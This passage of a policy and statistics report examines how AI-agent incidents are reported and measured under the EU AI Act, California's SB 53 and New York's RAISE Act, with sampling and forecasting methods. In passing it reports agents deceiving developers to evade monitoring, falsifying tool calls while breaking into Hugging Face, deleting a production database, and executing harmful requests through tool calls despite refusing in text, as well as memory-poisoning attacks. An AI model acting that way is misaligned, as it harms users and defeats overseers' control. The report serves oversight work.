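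National authorities pass every serious incident on to the Commission, but Article 73 has no clause on publishing the reports. Under the amending law on EUR-Lex, a provider whose system runs on its own general-purpose model generally reports to the Commission's AI Office instead. If OpenAI and a start-up each sold a high-risk agent built on the same OpenAI model, OpenAI would report to the AI Office and the start-up to a national authority. Someone would have to combine both sets of reports to notice a flaw in the shared model.

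Until the rules on high-risk systems take effect, it is also hard to say which providers the duty in Article 73 binds. The AI Act, including Article 73, has applied in general since 2 August 2026, as EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* sets out. But the amending law postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates will mostly stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly.

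The practical arrangements are also incomplete. The Commission had until August 2025 to issue guidance on Article 73 but published only a draft, in September (*AI Act: Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, 2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written in summer 2026, reports that the final version had not appeared and that several countries had yet to appoint the relevant authorities.

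Many agents will remain outside the duty even in 2028, because it applies to high-risk uses such as law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. An agent that pays a plumber's invoices does not fall under any of these uses, even if it loses a large amount of money.

### The EU's duty for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as having systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the AI Office. This duty applies whether or not anyone uses the model in a high-risk system. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Pustozerova and colleagues call its Commitment 9 the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting.

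The code's reporting deadlines are two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day category includes cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so it fits agent security incidents more closely than anything in Article 73. But it applies to model developers, who may never learn of an incident involving a customer's agent, such as a payment to a thief.

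The third draft of the code also called for a "root cause analysis" of each incident. Ezell and colleagues pointed out that the EU had not described how to conduct one or what information to base it on. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Commission published a reporting template for these models in November 2025.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

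- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

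Only the last kind requires no actual harm, and it excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception. The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The form has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. An analyst would not learn from these what permissions an agent had or how many runs took place without trouble.

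Members of the public can also file reports confidentially through a portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. CalMatters (2025) reports that nobody can obtain the contents through a public records request, and that legislators may receive redacted versions.

From 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary with anonymised totals. Few companies train models this large, so even an anonymous description could reveal whose model was involved. The office may therefore have to leave out much of the detail that would make the summary useful.

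New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, also covers developers of frontier models. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred.

### Harm as the trigger

Suppose the forged invoice plants false bank details in an agent's memory in January and the agent uses them in March. Even if the agent counted as high-risk, the provider would not have to report the compromise in February, because nobody had yet suffered harm. Pustozerova and colleagues identify this as a gap in Article 73, which requires providers to report harm but not compromise. The article does not cover weaknesses such as EchoLeak unless they lead to one of the listed harms.

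The table applies the two legal definitions to some familiar cases. The EU column shows how each case would be treated if the agent counted as high-risk. The entries are interpretations of the legal text, not official rulings.

| Event | "Serious incident" under the EU's Article 73 | "Critical safety incident" in California |
|---|---|---|
| False bank details enter an agent's memory | No | No |
| The agent pays the forger $5,000 | Only if the loss counts as serious | No |
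| Researchers demonstrate EchoLeak | No | No |
| A coding agent deletes PocketOS's database, causing a 30-hour outage | Possibly, as serious harm to property | No |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Possibly, as serious harm to property | Only if their deception meets the fourth definition |

Whether the Hugging Face case had to be reported depends on interpretation. METR found that some of the agents had falsified tool calls, and the exclusion for tests might not apply because OpenAI had set out to test hacking, not deception. But the developer would still be the first to decide whether the behaviour showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and if it decided not to report, the state might never learn that the question had come up.

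Collecting reports only after harm occurs delays warnings to other firms that received the same forged invoice. It also prevents statisticians from calculating how often compromises lead to harm. In an invented example, attackers poison the memories of 200 agents, and 10 of these agents later cause serious harm. An authority that collects only harmful cases would record 10 compromises and 10 harms. Without records of the other 190 compromises, it couldn't calculate that 5% led to harm.

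If the number of harmful cases falls to five the next year, the authority also won't know why. Attackers may have poisoned fewer memories, or banks may have stopped more of the payments. Only the first would suggest that agents had become harder to compromise. The authority could tell which had happened if it also received reports of harmless compromises.

There is still a good case for requiring companies to report an incident only if it caused harm. This gives them a fairly clear test and keeps the number of reports manageable. Axios reported that leading AI companies are examining tens of thousands of security incidents. If that is right, a duty to report every suspicious event could make the serious ones hard to find. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that administrative burden could cause failures.

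A narrower trigger might avoid this. A law could require a report when outside instructions lead an agent to make an unauthorized tool call, or when those instructions remain in its memory after the session ends. This would cover January's change to the bank details but exclude a blocked prompt injection. Firms could report monthly totals of such cases and file full reports only for those that caused harm.

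Other laws may require firms to report the break-in itself. The EU's data protection law, for example, covers many leaks of personal data. But a firm can describe what leaked without mentioning that an agent leaked it, so these reports may not help anyone count agent incidents.

### Why six months of logs may not be enough

The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs from high-risk systems. Article 12, in the European Commission's text, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to retain the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. All three articles are in the postponed part of the Act, so the minimum will not apply before December 2027.

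Slow memory poisoning could outlast a six-month log retention period. Suppose an attacker sends an agent five documents, one on the first of each month from January to May, and each adds a harmless-looking entry to its memory. Together, the entries cause the agent to treat the attacker's bank account as the supplier's new one. The agent pays the attacker in September, and the firm notices on 15 October. If the firm deletes logs after six months, those from before 15 April are gone. The investigator finds only May's document and may conclude that the attack began there, remove that entry and leave the other four.

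How often this would happen depends on how long attacks stay hidden. If the time from planting to discovery follows an exponential distribution with an average of *m* months, and the firm keeps logs for *R* months, the share of cases in which the log of the planting has gone is

*e*^(−*R*/*m*)

With *R* = 6, the share is 14% for an average delay of three months, 37% for six months and 61% for a year. If the average were six months, the firm would need to keep logs for about 18 months to preserve the record of the planting in 95% of cases. Nobody has published a measured average for memory poisoning in real deployments, so these figures show only how much the share depends on the average delay.

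Keeping every log for 18 months would make the privacy and storage problems worse. Firms could instead keep a short record for each memory entry, for as long as the entry remains in memory, showing which document it came from, when the agent wrote it and in which session. In the example, the investigator could then trace all five entries even after the full logs had been deleted. Article 19's "appropriate" period gives regulators some room to ask for this.

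The AI Office can also order a company to retain data on the systems the Office supervises, but this helps only with logs that still exist.

SB 53 requires developers who publish redacted documents to keep the unredacted versions for five years. This rule doesn't require anyone to keep an agent's logs.

### 84 days from access to notice

Reporting deadlines usually start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so they don't limit how long the company takes to discover it. For example, a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

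The day in August determines how the delay divides. The table gives the two extremes and compares them with the deadlines of 15 days and 72 hours.

| | Discovery on 1 August | Discovery on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Days from access to discovery | 44 | 74 |
| Days from discovery to notice | 40 | 10 |
| Total delay if notice had followed after 15 days | 59 | 89 |
| Total delay if notice had followed after 72 hours | 47 | 77 |

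More than half of the 84 days therefore passed before OpenAI knew about the access. If OpenAI discovered it on or after 26 August, its notice would have met a 15-day deadline. Even under the 72-hour limit, the total delay would have been between 47 and 77 days, so faster detection could have saved more time than a stricter deadline.

An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes SB 53's reporting deadline as 15 days from the incident, but the enacted law counts from discovery. Counting from the incident would have put the deadline in the Medicare case at 3 July, weeks before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. But if the count starts at discovery, it never starts for a company that doesn't search its records. A duty to search would address this. It could require a developer to scan a random sample of its agents' runs each month and report what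 it found and how many runs it checked.

Neither the EU's nor California's law would have given the Australian government a right to be told. Article 73 reports go to authorities in the EU. SB 53 allows California to pass reports to its own agencies and the US federal government, but doesn't mention foreign governments. An agent can reach a computer in any country, and the government responsible for that computer may have to rely on the developer choosing to tell it.

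### What aviation can and cannot teach

Aviation authorities faced a similar problem because pilots and controllers often know about mistakes that didn't cause a crash. In the United States, NASA, which has no power to take away a licence, runs a voluntary system that accepts their reports, including those of near misses, and removes the names. The Federal Aviation Administration can punish pilots, but it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within 10 days.

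The EU's aviation Regulation 376/2014 makes it mandatory to report certain events, provides a voluntary channel for others and requires identifying details to be removed. Under its principle of "just culture", people aren't punished for honest mistakes but remain responsible for gross negligence. Pustozerova and colleagues argue that the regulation shows a duty to report is compatible with protecting the person who reports, and that AI reporting under Article 73 of the AI Act could adopt a similar approach.

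This protection encourages reports, but it also affects which events people report. A pilot who may have broken a rule has more reason to file than one who noticed a confusing sign. If the authorities made the waiver more generous, reports would rise without any change in safety. NASA's warning that its reports can't establish how often events occur would also apply to a voluntary system for AI agents.

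Mandatory reporting should leave fewer gaps in the record of events that companies detect and that clearly qualify. It doesn't capture undetected events, and the threat of a fine may discourage staff from writing down borderline cases. A voluntary channel can collect those cases, but companies may choose which ones to report. California requires reports about more powerful models and encourages them for less powerful ones. It keeps reports confidential, but its reporting rules have no equivalent of the aviation waiver.

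*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, 2026) separates the choices a government has to make: what the system is for, who reports to whom, whether harm must have occurred, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. A regulator needs names to punish violations, but an agency trying to learn from near misses may receive more reports if it can't punish anyone. Using one channel for both purposes risks serving both poorly.

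Gailmard, Spence and Ho argue in *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) that a government can start with a modest reporting system and expand it, without creating a large new agency. For agents, early reports would show which questions on the form people can answer. However, every change to the form or to the definition of an incident makes it harder to compare one year's data with the next.

The comparison with aviation is limited because a pilot who nearly hits another aircraft usually knows it, while an agent may come close to deleting a database when nobody is watching. Often the only evidence is in a log, so protecting employees who report is useful, but someone also has to search the records of runs that seemed normal.

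### Case reports or sampled monitoring

Health authorities count the cases that doctors report, but they also follow selected clinics or groups of people to learn how common a disease is. An equivalent for agents would be to follow a random sample of deployments for a fixed period and record exposure, near misses and harm in the same way for each. Unlike case reports, which start from an event that someone noticed, this monitoring would include deployments in which nothing went wrong.

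Suppose an agency monitors 200 deployments for a year, each with 5,000 runs, and finds 40 incidents. (All figures in this example are invented.) The rate is 40 per million runs. If the incidents were independent, the 95% interval would be about 28 to 52. But runs in the same deployment share permissions, tools and memory, so they are not independent. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate:

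1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of runs per deployment and *ρ* is the correlation between runs in the same deployment. Even with *ρ* = 0.001, the factor is about 6, and the interval widens to between 10 and 70. Monitoring 1,000 deployments with 1,000 runs each would cover the same number of runs but reduce the factor to about 2 and narrow the interval to between 22 and 58. An agency with a limited budget should therefore monitor many firms briefly rather than a few thoroughly.

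The sample would also help estimate what share of incidents case reports capture. If agents across the economy complete 500 million runs a year, a rate of 40 per million implies 20,000 incidents. If firms file 200 case reports about the same kinds of incident, about 1% of incidents reach the authority. That share is the product of detection and disclosure in the four-factor identity, and it can't be calculated from case reports alone. With the wider interval from the 200 deployments, it could be anywhere from 0.6% to 4%, which is imprecise but enough to rule out the possibility that the authority learns of most incidents.

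The agency could separate detection from disclosure by comparing the incidents its monitors found with those each firm had noticed. If the firms noticed 10 of the 40 incidents, they detected 25%. If they reported 1% of all incidents, they disclosed about 4% of what they detected. Firms that detected 4% and disclosed 25% of those would also report 1% overall, but the right response would be different.

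Monitoring a sample of runs would be a poor way to find rare disasters. An event that occurs once in 100 million runs has about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. A case-reporting system that covers every deployment is much more likely to detect it. A government that wants to measure the rate of common failures and learn early of catastrophic ones therefore needs both methods.

The agency would have difficulty drawing a sample because many organisations can't list their agents. It could instead select customer accounts through the models' developers and collect logs and outcomes from those customers. If participation were voluntary, careful firms might be the most willing to join, which would make the estimated rate too low. Firms might also supervise their agents more closely while the agency was watching.

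None of the reporting duties described here requires anyone to report exposure. The closest legal basis for collecting it is Article 72 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. Under the amending law on EUR-Lex, the Commission must issue guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. The Commission could use the template to request the number of runs, the share that could take irreversible actions without approval, and the number of runs checked for incidents. The template would cover only high-risk systems, so measuring ordinary business agents would still require a separate sample.

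## Whether early figures can be extrapolated

Until somebody monitors a random sample of deployments, anyone estimating how much harm agents do has to extrapolate from other figures. People extrapolate from chat-based systems to agents, from a selected sample to all deployments, and from the past to the future. Each extrapolation is valid only if certain things stay constant.

| From | To | What has to stay the same |
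|---|---|---|
| Chat-based systems | Agents | How the model behaves once it has tools, and how often bad behaviour leads to harm |
| A selected sample | All deployments | The mix of systems, tasks and users, and how often events of each kind come to light |
| The past | The future | Models, permissions and attackers' methods, as well as detection and disclosure |

### From chat-based systems to agents

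In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models refuse harmful requests as often when they have tools as they do in chat, using 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They wrote each request as a plain chat message, as a message to a model with tools, and as a tool message with added pressure of the kind found in jailbreaks. The tools could, for example, place a trade or change a student's grade. Twenty fixed rules flagged unsafe calls, such as one that left a required approval field empty.

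The table covers the harmful requests, without the added pressure.

| Model | Did not refuse in chat | Made an unsafe tool call | Made an unsafe call after refusing the same request in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 24.7% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 33.3% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

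Chat figures can overstate or understate the risk of unsafe tool calls. Qwen and Llama look equally safe in chat, but Qwen made unsafe calls almost twice as often. Mistral, Gemma and Command R did better with tools than their chat results suggest. The rate of unsafe calls was about a third of the chat failure rate for Command R and more than twice that rate for Qwen, so no single multiplier converts chat failure rates into rates of unsafe calls.

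A low rate of unsafe calls can also mean that a model rarely uses its tools. Command R called a tool for 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, unsafe calls after a refusal in chat rose from 8% to 18%. Making this model more useful as an agent might therefore also make it more dangerous, even if its answers in chat stayed the same.

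The tests covered five open-weight models without memory or planning, so the percentages may not apply to the leading commercial agents. The tool versions also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the model's abilities. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found a similar gap in six models. Some refused a request in their text while their tool calls carried it out. This happened 219 times even with a system prompt that stressed safety, and a grader who read only the text would have marked all 219 as safe.

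Both studies concern users who ask for something harmful. Chat data are even less useful for predicting other agent failures, because a chat system that can't delete files and has no memory provides no rates of accidental deletion or memory poisoning to extrapolate from.

### From a selected sample to all deployments

A sample can represent all deployments if an event's chance of being included doesn't depend on what the analyst wants to measure. Public data on agents don't meet this condition. In the Agent Incident Registry, for instance, most of the apparent link between autonomy and harm came from differences in how events became public.

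*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US securities regulator, cautions that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking organisations. Its sample contains only companies that file with the regulator, so it excludes OpenAI, which the incident data link to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

Self-driving cars are a rare case where a news-based sample can be checked against a fuller record. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the state's records with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

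The two series had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 means they moved together perfectly and 0 means they had no linear relationship. Allowing for delays of up to six months raised it only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues also used each series to sort the months into phases, such as rapid expansion. The labels matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Only two of the five lasting shifts in the number of collisions in the state's records also appeared in the database.

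Small numbers and differences in coverage explain part of the mismatch. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, and even a random sample that small would follow the total only loosely. It also includes some crashes that the state's records don't, such as those outside California. Still, using the database to judge when collisions were rising would have worked little better than guessing. Agent incidents are probably harder to track this way because a leaked file, unlike a collision, may leave no visible trace.

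### Estimating what no list contains

Two incomplete lists can sometimes reveal how much both have missed. Suppose one list has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 60 appear on both. The second list contains 60 of the first list's 200, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, its 150 entries imply a total of 500. In general, for lists of *n*₁ and *n*₂ incidents that share *m*, the estimate is

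*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

The lists contain 290 different incidents between them, so 210 are missing from both. This method is called capture–recapture because ecologists count animals by tagging some and seeing how many of the next catch have tags. The estimate of undiscovered bad runs from two separate searches of the same test uses the same method.

The method requires the lists to be independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other incident to be on the second. Lists built from news reports don't meet this requirement. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 incidents occur but only 300 reach the press. One database includes 200 of the 300 and another includes 150. If they choose independently from the press reports, they will share about 100 incidents, and the formula will give a total of 200 × 150 / 100 = 300, which omits the 700 incidents that never reached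 the press.

Mengesha and colleagues believe that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on substantially overlapping sources, so comparing them would probably produce this error. Kumar and colleagues say that the duplicates they merged while building their registry can't show how many events nobody disclosed either, because the source channels overlapped and weren't random samples.

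Poor matching causes the opposite error. If editors fail to recognise 20 of the 60 shared incidents in the first example, the overlap falls to 40 and the estimate rises from 500 to 750.

Lists from separate sources would work better, such as an insurer's claims and a developer's search of its logs. But the estimate can still depend on the statistical model. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) applied six models to records of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among US military personnel deployed in the 1991 Gulf War, and the estimates ranged from 40 to 53 cases. Correcting for missed cases also raised the annual rate among the deployed from 1.5 to 1.7 times the rate among those not deployed, because the records had missed a larger share of the deployed patients. A comparison of two developers' agents could be distorted in the same way if one developer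 searches its logs more carefully than the other.

Estimating the total harm from missing incidents requires estimating how serious they were as well as how many there were. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) therefore treats both the number of unrecorded incidents and the deaths in each as unknown. Unrecorded agent incidents may well cause smaller losses than recorded ones. If so, multiplying an estimated 500 missing incidents by the average recorded loss would exaggerate the total.

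### What clean test runs can prove

For a single system, an evaluator can avoid the problem of selective reporting by running the agent many times and checking every run. If nothing goes wrong, the failure rate may still be above zero. Let *p* be the chance that a run fails. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with that result is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

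(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* runs without a failure is therefore about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. This bound is slightly lower than the upper end of the two-sided Wilson interval because it puts the whole 5% on one side.

After 10,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. For an agent that makes a million runs a day, that allows up to 300 failures a day, or about 110,000 a year. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million clean runs. An agent with a real problem is also quite likely to pass the test. If one run in 100,000 fails, the agent will cause about 10 failures a day, yet it has a 90% chance of completing 10,000 test runs without any.

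The rule assumes that the runs are independent and that somebody would notice every failure. The table shows what happens when these assumptions fail.

| 10,000 clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs, every failure noticed | 0.03% | 300 |
| Independent runs, half of failures noticed | 0.06% | 600 |
| 100 tasks run 100 times each, with the same result every time | 3% | 30,000 |

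In the last row, repeating each task adds no information, so the evaluator really has only 100 observations.

Few organisations can run millions of tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict rare failures from much smaller tests. The method estimates the probability that each query produces a harmful output, rather than recording only a pass or fail. Many queries that seem to fail as attacks have a small chance of working. At large scale, much of the risk comes from the few most dangerous queries, so the method fits a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extends it to estimate the risk at that scale.

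In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. A tenfold error is large for a firm budgeting for losses, but such forecasts may be accurate enough to warn a developer that a system with no failures in a small test will fail when it handles more queries.

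The forecasts depend on the test queries coming from the same distribution as the real ones. Attackers who adapt will violate this assumption, because they keep changing their queries until something works. The rule of three has the same limitation, so with either method, a test on ordinary invoices cannot bound the failure rate on forged ones.

### From the past to the future

To interpret a trend, an analyst has to divide the change in recorded incidents among the four factors in the identity. Rearranged for two periods, it becomes

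change in incident rate = change in recorded incidents / (change in exposure × change in detection × change in disclosure)

Suppose recorded incidents rise by 50% while exposure triples. The rate then depends on what happened to detection and disclosure together.

| Detection × disclosure | Calculation | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to a quarter | 1.5 / (3 × 0.25) = 2 | Doubles |
| Halves | 1.5 / (3 × 0.5) = 1 | Stays the same |
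| Stays the same | 1.5 / (3 × 1) = 0.5 | Halves |
| Doubles | 1.5 / (3 × 2) = 0.25 | Falls to a quarter |

The same published rise therefore fits an agent that has become twice as dangerous or one that has become four times safer.

StackGen, which sells a platform for running software operations, analysed almost 180,000 public records and found that AI incidents had increased sixfold in three years, according to Channel Dive. That is growth of about 82% a year. Channel Dive reports no measure of exposure, so the change in the incident rate can't be calculated.

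Use of AI grew quickly over much of the same period. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, according to figures collected by Mengesha and colleagues, a sixfold rise in less than two years. If use of the systems in StackGen's records also grew sixfold over the three years, and detection and disclosure stayed constant, the incident rate did not change; if use only doubled, the rate tripled. Chatbot users are a poor proxy for companies' AI systems, so this comparison shows only that growth in use could plausibly explain the whole rise in incidents.

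The spread of AI into ordinary software may also have changed what counts as an AI incident. Once a payment company adds an AI assistant, an outage that would have counted as a software failure in 2023 may now count as an AI incident.

The sixfold rise is almost no evidence about agents in particular. StackGen found that AI accounted for one in ten of the incidents it studied, which would be about 18,000 if each record is one incident. It counted at least nine cases since last year in which agents wiped data, deleted databases or destroyed live systems. Even if the total for all AI keeps growing at 82% a year, the number of such agent cases could grow much faster or slower.

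Changes in how hard people look for incidents can also alter a trend. The editor of the AI Incident Database (2026), for example, searched Balkan news for missed cases. Recent months may look safer than they were because incidents can be reported late. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between a self-driving car incident and its report, so the latest six months of a database are likely to be incomplete.

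Good exposure data help, but they may not be enough to establish a trend. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of self-driving incidents was almost flat while the number per million miles declined. Abraham and colleagues infer that growth in driving, not worsening safety, explains the incidents. But if the rate had no real trend, a decline at least this large would still occur by chance about 27% of the time, so even four years of mileage data couldn't establish that the cars were getting safer.

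Deliberate attacks are harder still to extrapolate because the relevant exposure is the number of attempts, which attackers don't report. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for either cyberattacks or deepfake scams using their method. An agent's past rate of successful attacks also depends on how hard criminals have tried so far. If stealing through agents becomes more profitable than phishing, the rate can rise without any change in the agents.

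### Gartner's forecast

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, predicts that 25% of enterprise generative AI applications will have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025. It also expects 15% to have at least one major incident a year by 2029, up from 3%. It attributes the rise mainly to the spread of agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, which Gartner says was designed primarily for flexibility and ease of use. The announcement describes no sample or method and doesn't define "minor", so readers can't use it to check the 9% starting figure.

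The forecast concerns the share of applications with at least five incidents, so a rise from 9% to 25% does not mean that incidents will nearly triple. A modest increase in the average number of incidents can push many more applications over that threshold. If every application had the same expected number of incidents and they occurred independently, the Poisson model would give an average of about 2.35 incidents per application for the 9% and 3.37 for the 25%, an increase of only 43%.

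Clustering would change this result. If all the incidents occurred in badly run applications, each with the same number every year, and such applications grew from 9% to 25% of all applications, the average number of incidents per application would increase by a factor of 2.8. Gartner's figures are compatible with both cases.

Neither case gives the risk per use. If each application handles twice as many requests in 2028 as in 2025, a 43% rise in incidents per application would mean that incidents per request fell by nearly 30%. An engineer who wants to know whether agents are becoming safer should look at the rate per request, though an insurer that covers applications should care about the rate per application.

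The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor includes Gartner's forecast as an entry, *Gartner Warns of Rising Security Incidents in Generative AI Applications by 2028*. The entry is labelled a hazard and notes that no specific incident has occurred. An analyst who used the monitor's growing total to support the forecast would be counting the forecast as evidence for itself.

### When a few cases do most of the harm

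Even a reliable count of future incidents would not give the future harm, because losses vary so much. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large losses are rare but still frequent enough to dominate the total. A standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is

(*m* / *x*)^*α*

where *m* is the smallest possible loss and a lower *α* makes huge losses more common. With invented values of *m* = $1,000 and *α* = 1.1, half of all incidents cost less than about $1,900. The average, *αm*/(*α* − 1), is $11,000. The costliest 1% of incidents, each above about $66,000, cause about 66% of all losses.

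An analyst with the first 50 cases has a 61% chance of having seen none from that top 1%. Her average would then be around $3,800, roughly a third of the true figure. When a huge loss does occur, the average will jump, and agents may seem to have become more dangerous even though the distribution hasn't changed. If *α* is 1 or lower, the theoretical average is infinite, and the observed average tends to keep rising as more cases arrive.

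It is not known whether losses from agents follow such a distribution. Kumar and colleagues left financial losses out of their analysis because too few sources reported them. But related data, including the UK's counts of cyber crimes per victim and the estimates of self-harm linked to chatbots, are very uneven.

Selective disclosure has the opposite effect if large losses are more likely to reach the press. An early collection of incidents can therefore overstate the loss from an ordinary failure while missing the rare disasters that will make up most of the eventual total.

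### Too low, too high, or both

Many people argue that today's figures understate the harm from agents. Daniel Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, told TIME that all the world's reporting covers only a fraction of the harm people experience. Some harm from agents is also hard to count, because thefts can leave no trace on the victim's side and an agent's mistakes can appear under an employee's name.

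Others argue that the figures are inflated, because disclosures and demonstrations make up most of the Agent Incident Registry and security vendors paid for most of the surveys. Atherton himself accepts that the rise in AI incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different figures. The count of harmful incidents is almost certainly too low, because the registry's 81 cases of realized harm by generative AI systems include only those that became public. Totals that mix demonstrations with harm are likely to be too high, as are survey percentages based on broad questions, and there is no reason to expect these errors to offset the undercount.

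The risk per run could also be low even if harms are undercounted. Suppose agents had made a billion runs while the 81 harms occurred. If one harmful incident in 100 became public, the true number would be 8,100, or about eight per million runs. If only one in 10,000 became public, the rate would be 810 per million. The public count is far too low in both cases, but the risk per run is 100 times higher in the second.

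Some uses of early figures don't depend on these unknowns. One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen, however the case came to light. EchoLeak, for example, showed that an assistant can leak data without the user clicking on anything.

Incident records can also show what tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues suggest that tests for failures without an attacker should contain no malicious content and should vary the agent's workload, permissions, stored state and chances of recovery. They warn against prioritizing tests by the number of records in each category, because that number depends on what people choose to publish.

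A firm can put an upper limit on the failure rate of one system in one setting. If its agent has paid 10,000 invoices and someone has checked every payment and found no errors, the rule of three gives a reasonable upper bound of about 0.03% on the error rate for the next invoices of the same kind. The bound no longer holds if the firm changes the model, the permissions or the mix of suppliers. A firm that pays 2,000 invoices between model updates therefore cannot use this method to show a failure rate below about 0.15%, however many years it goes without an error.
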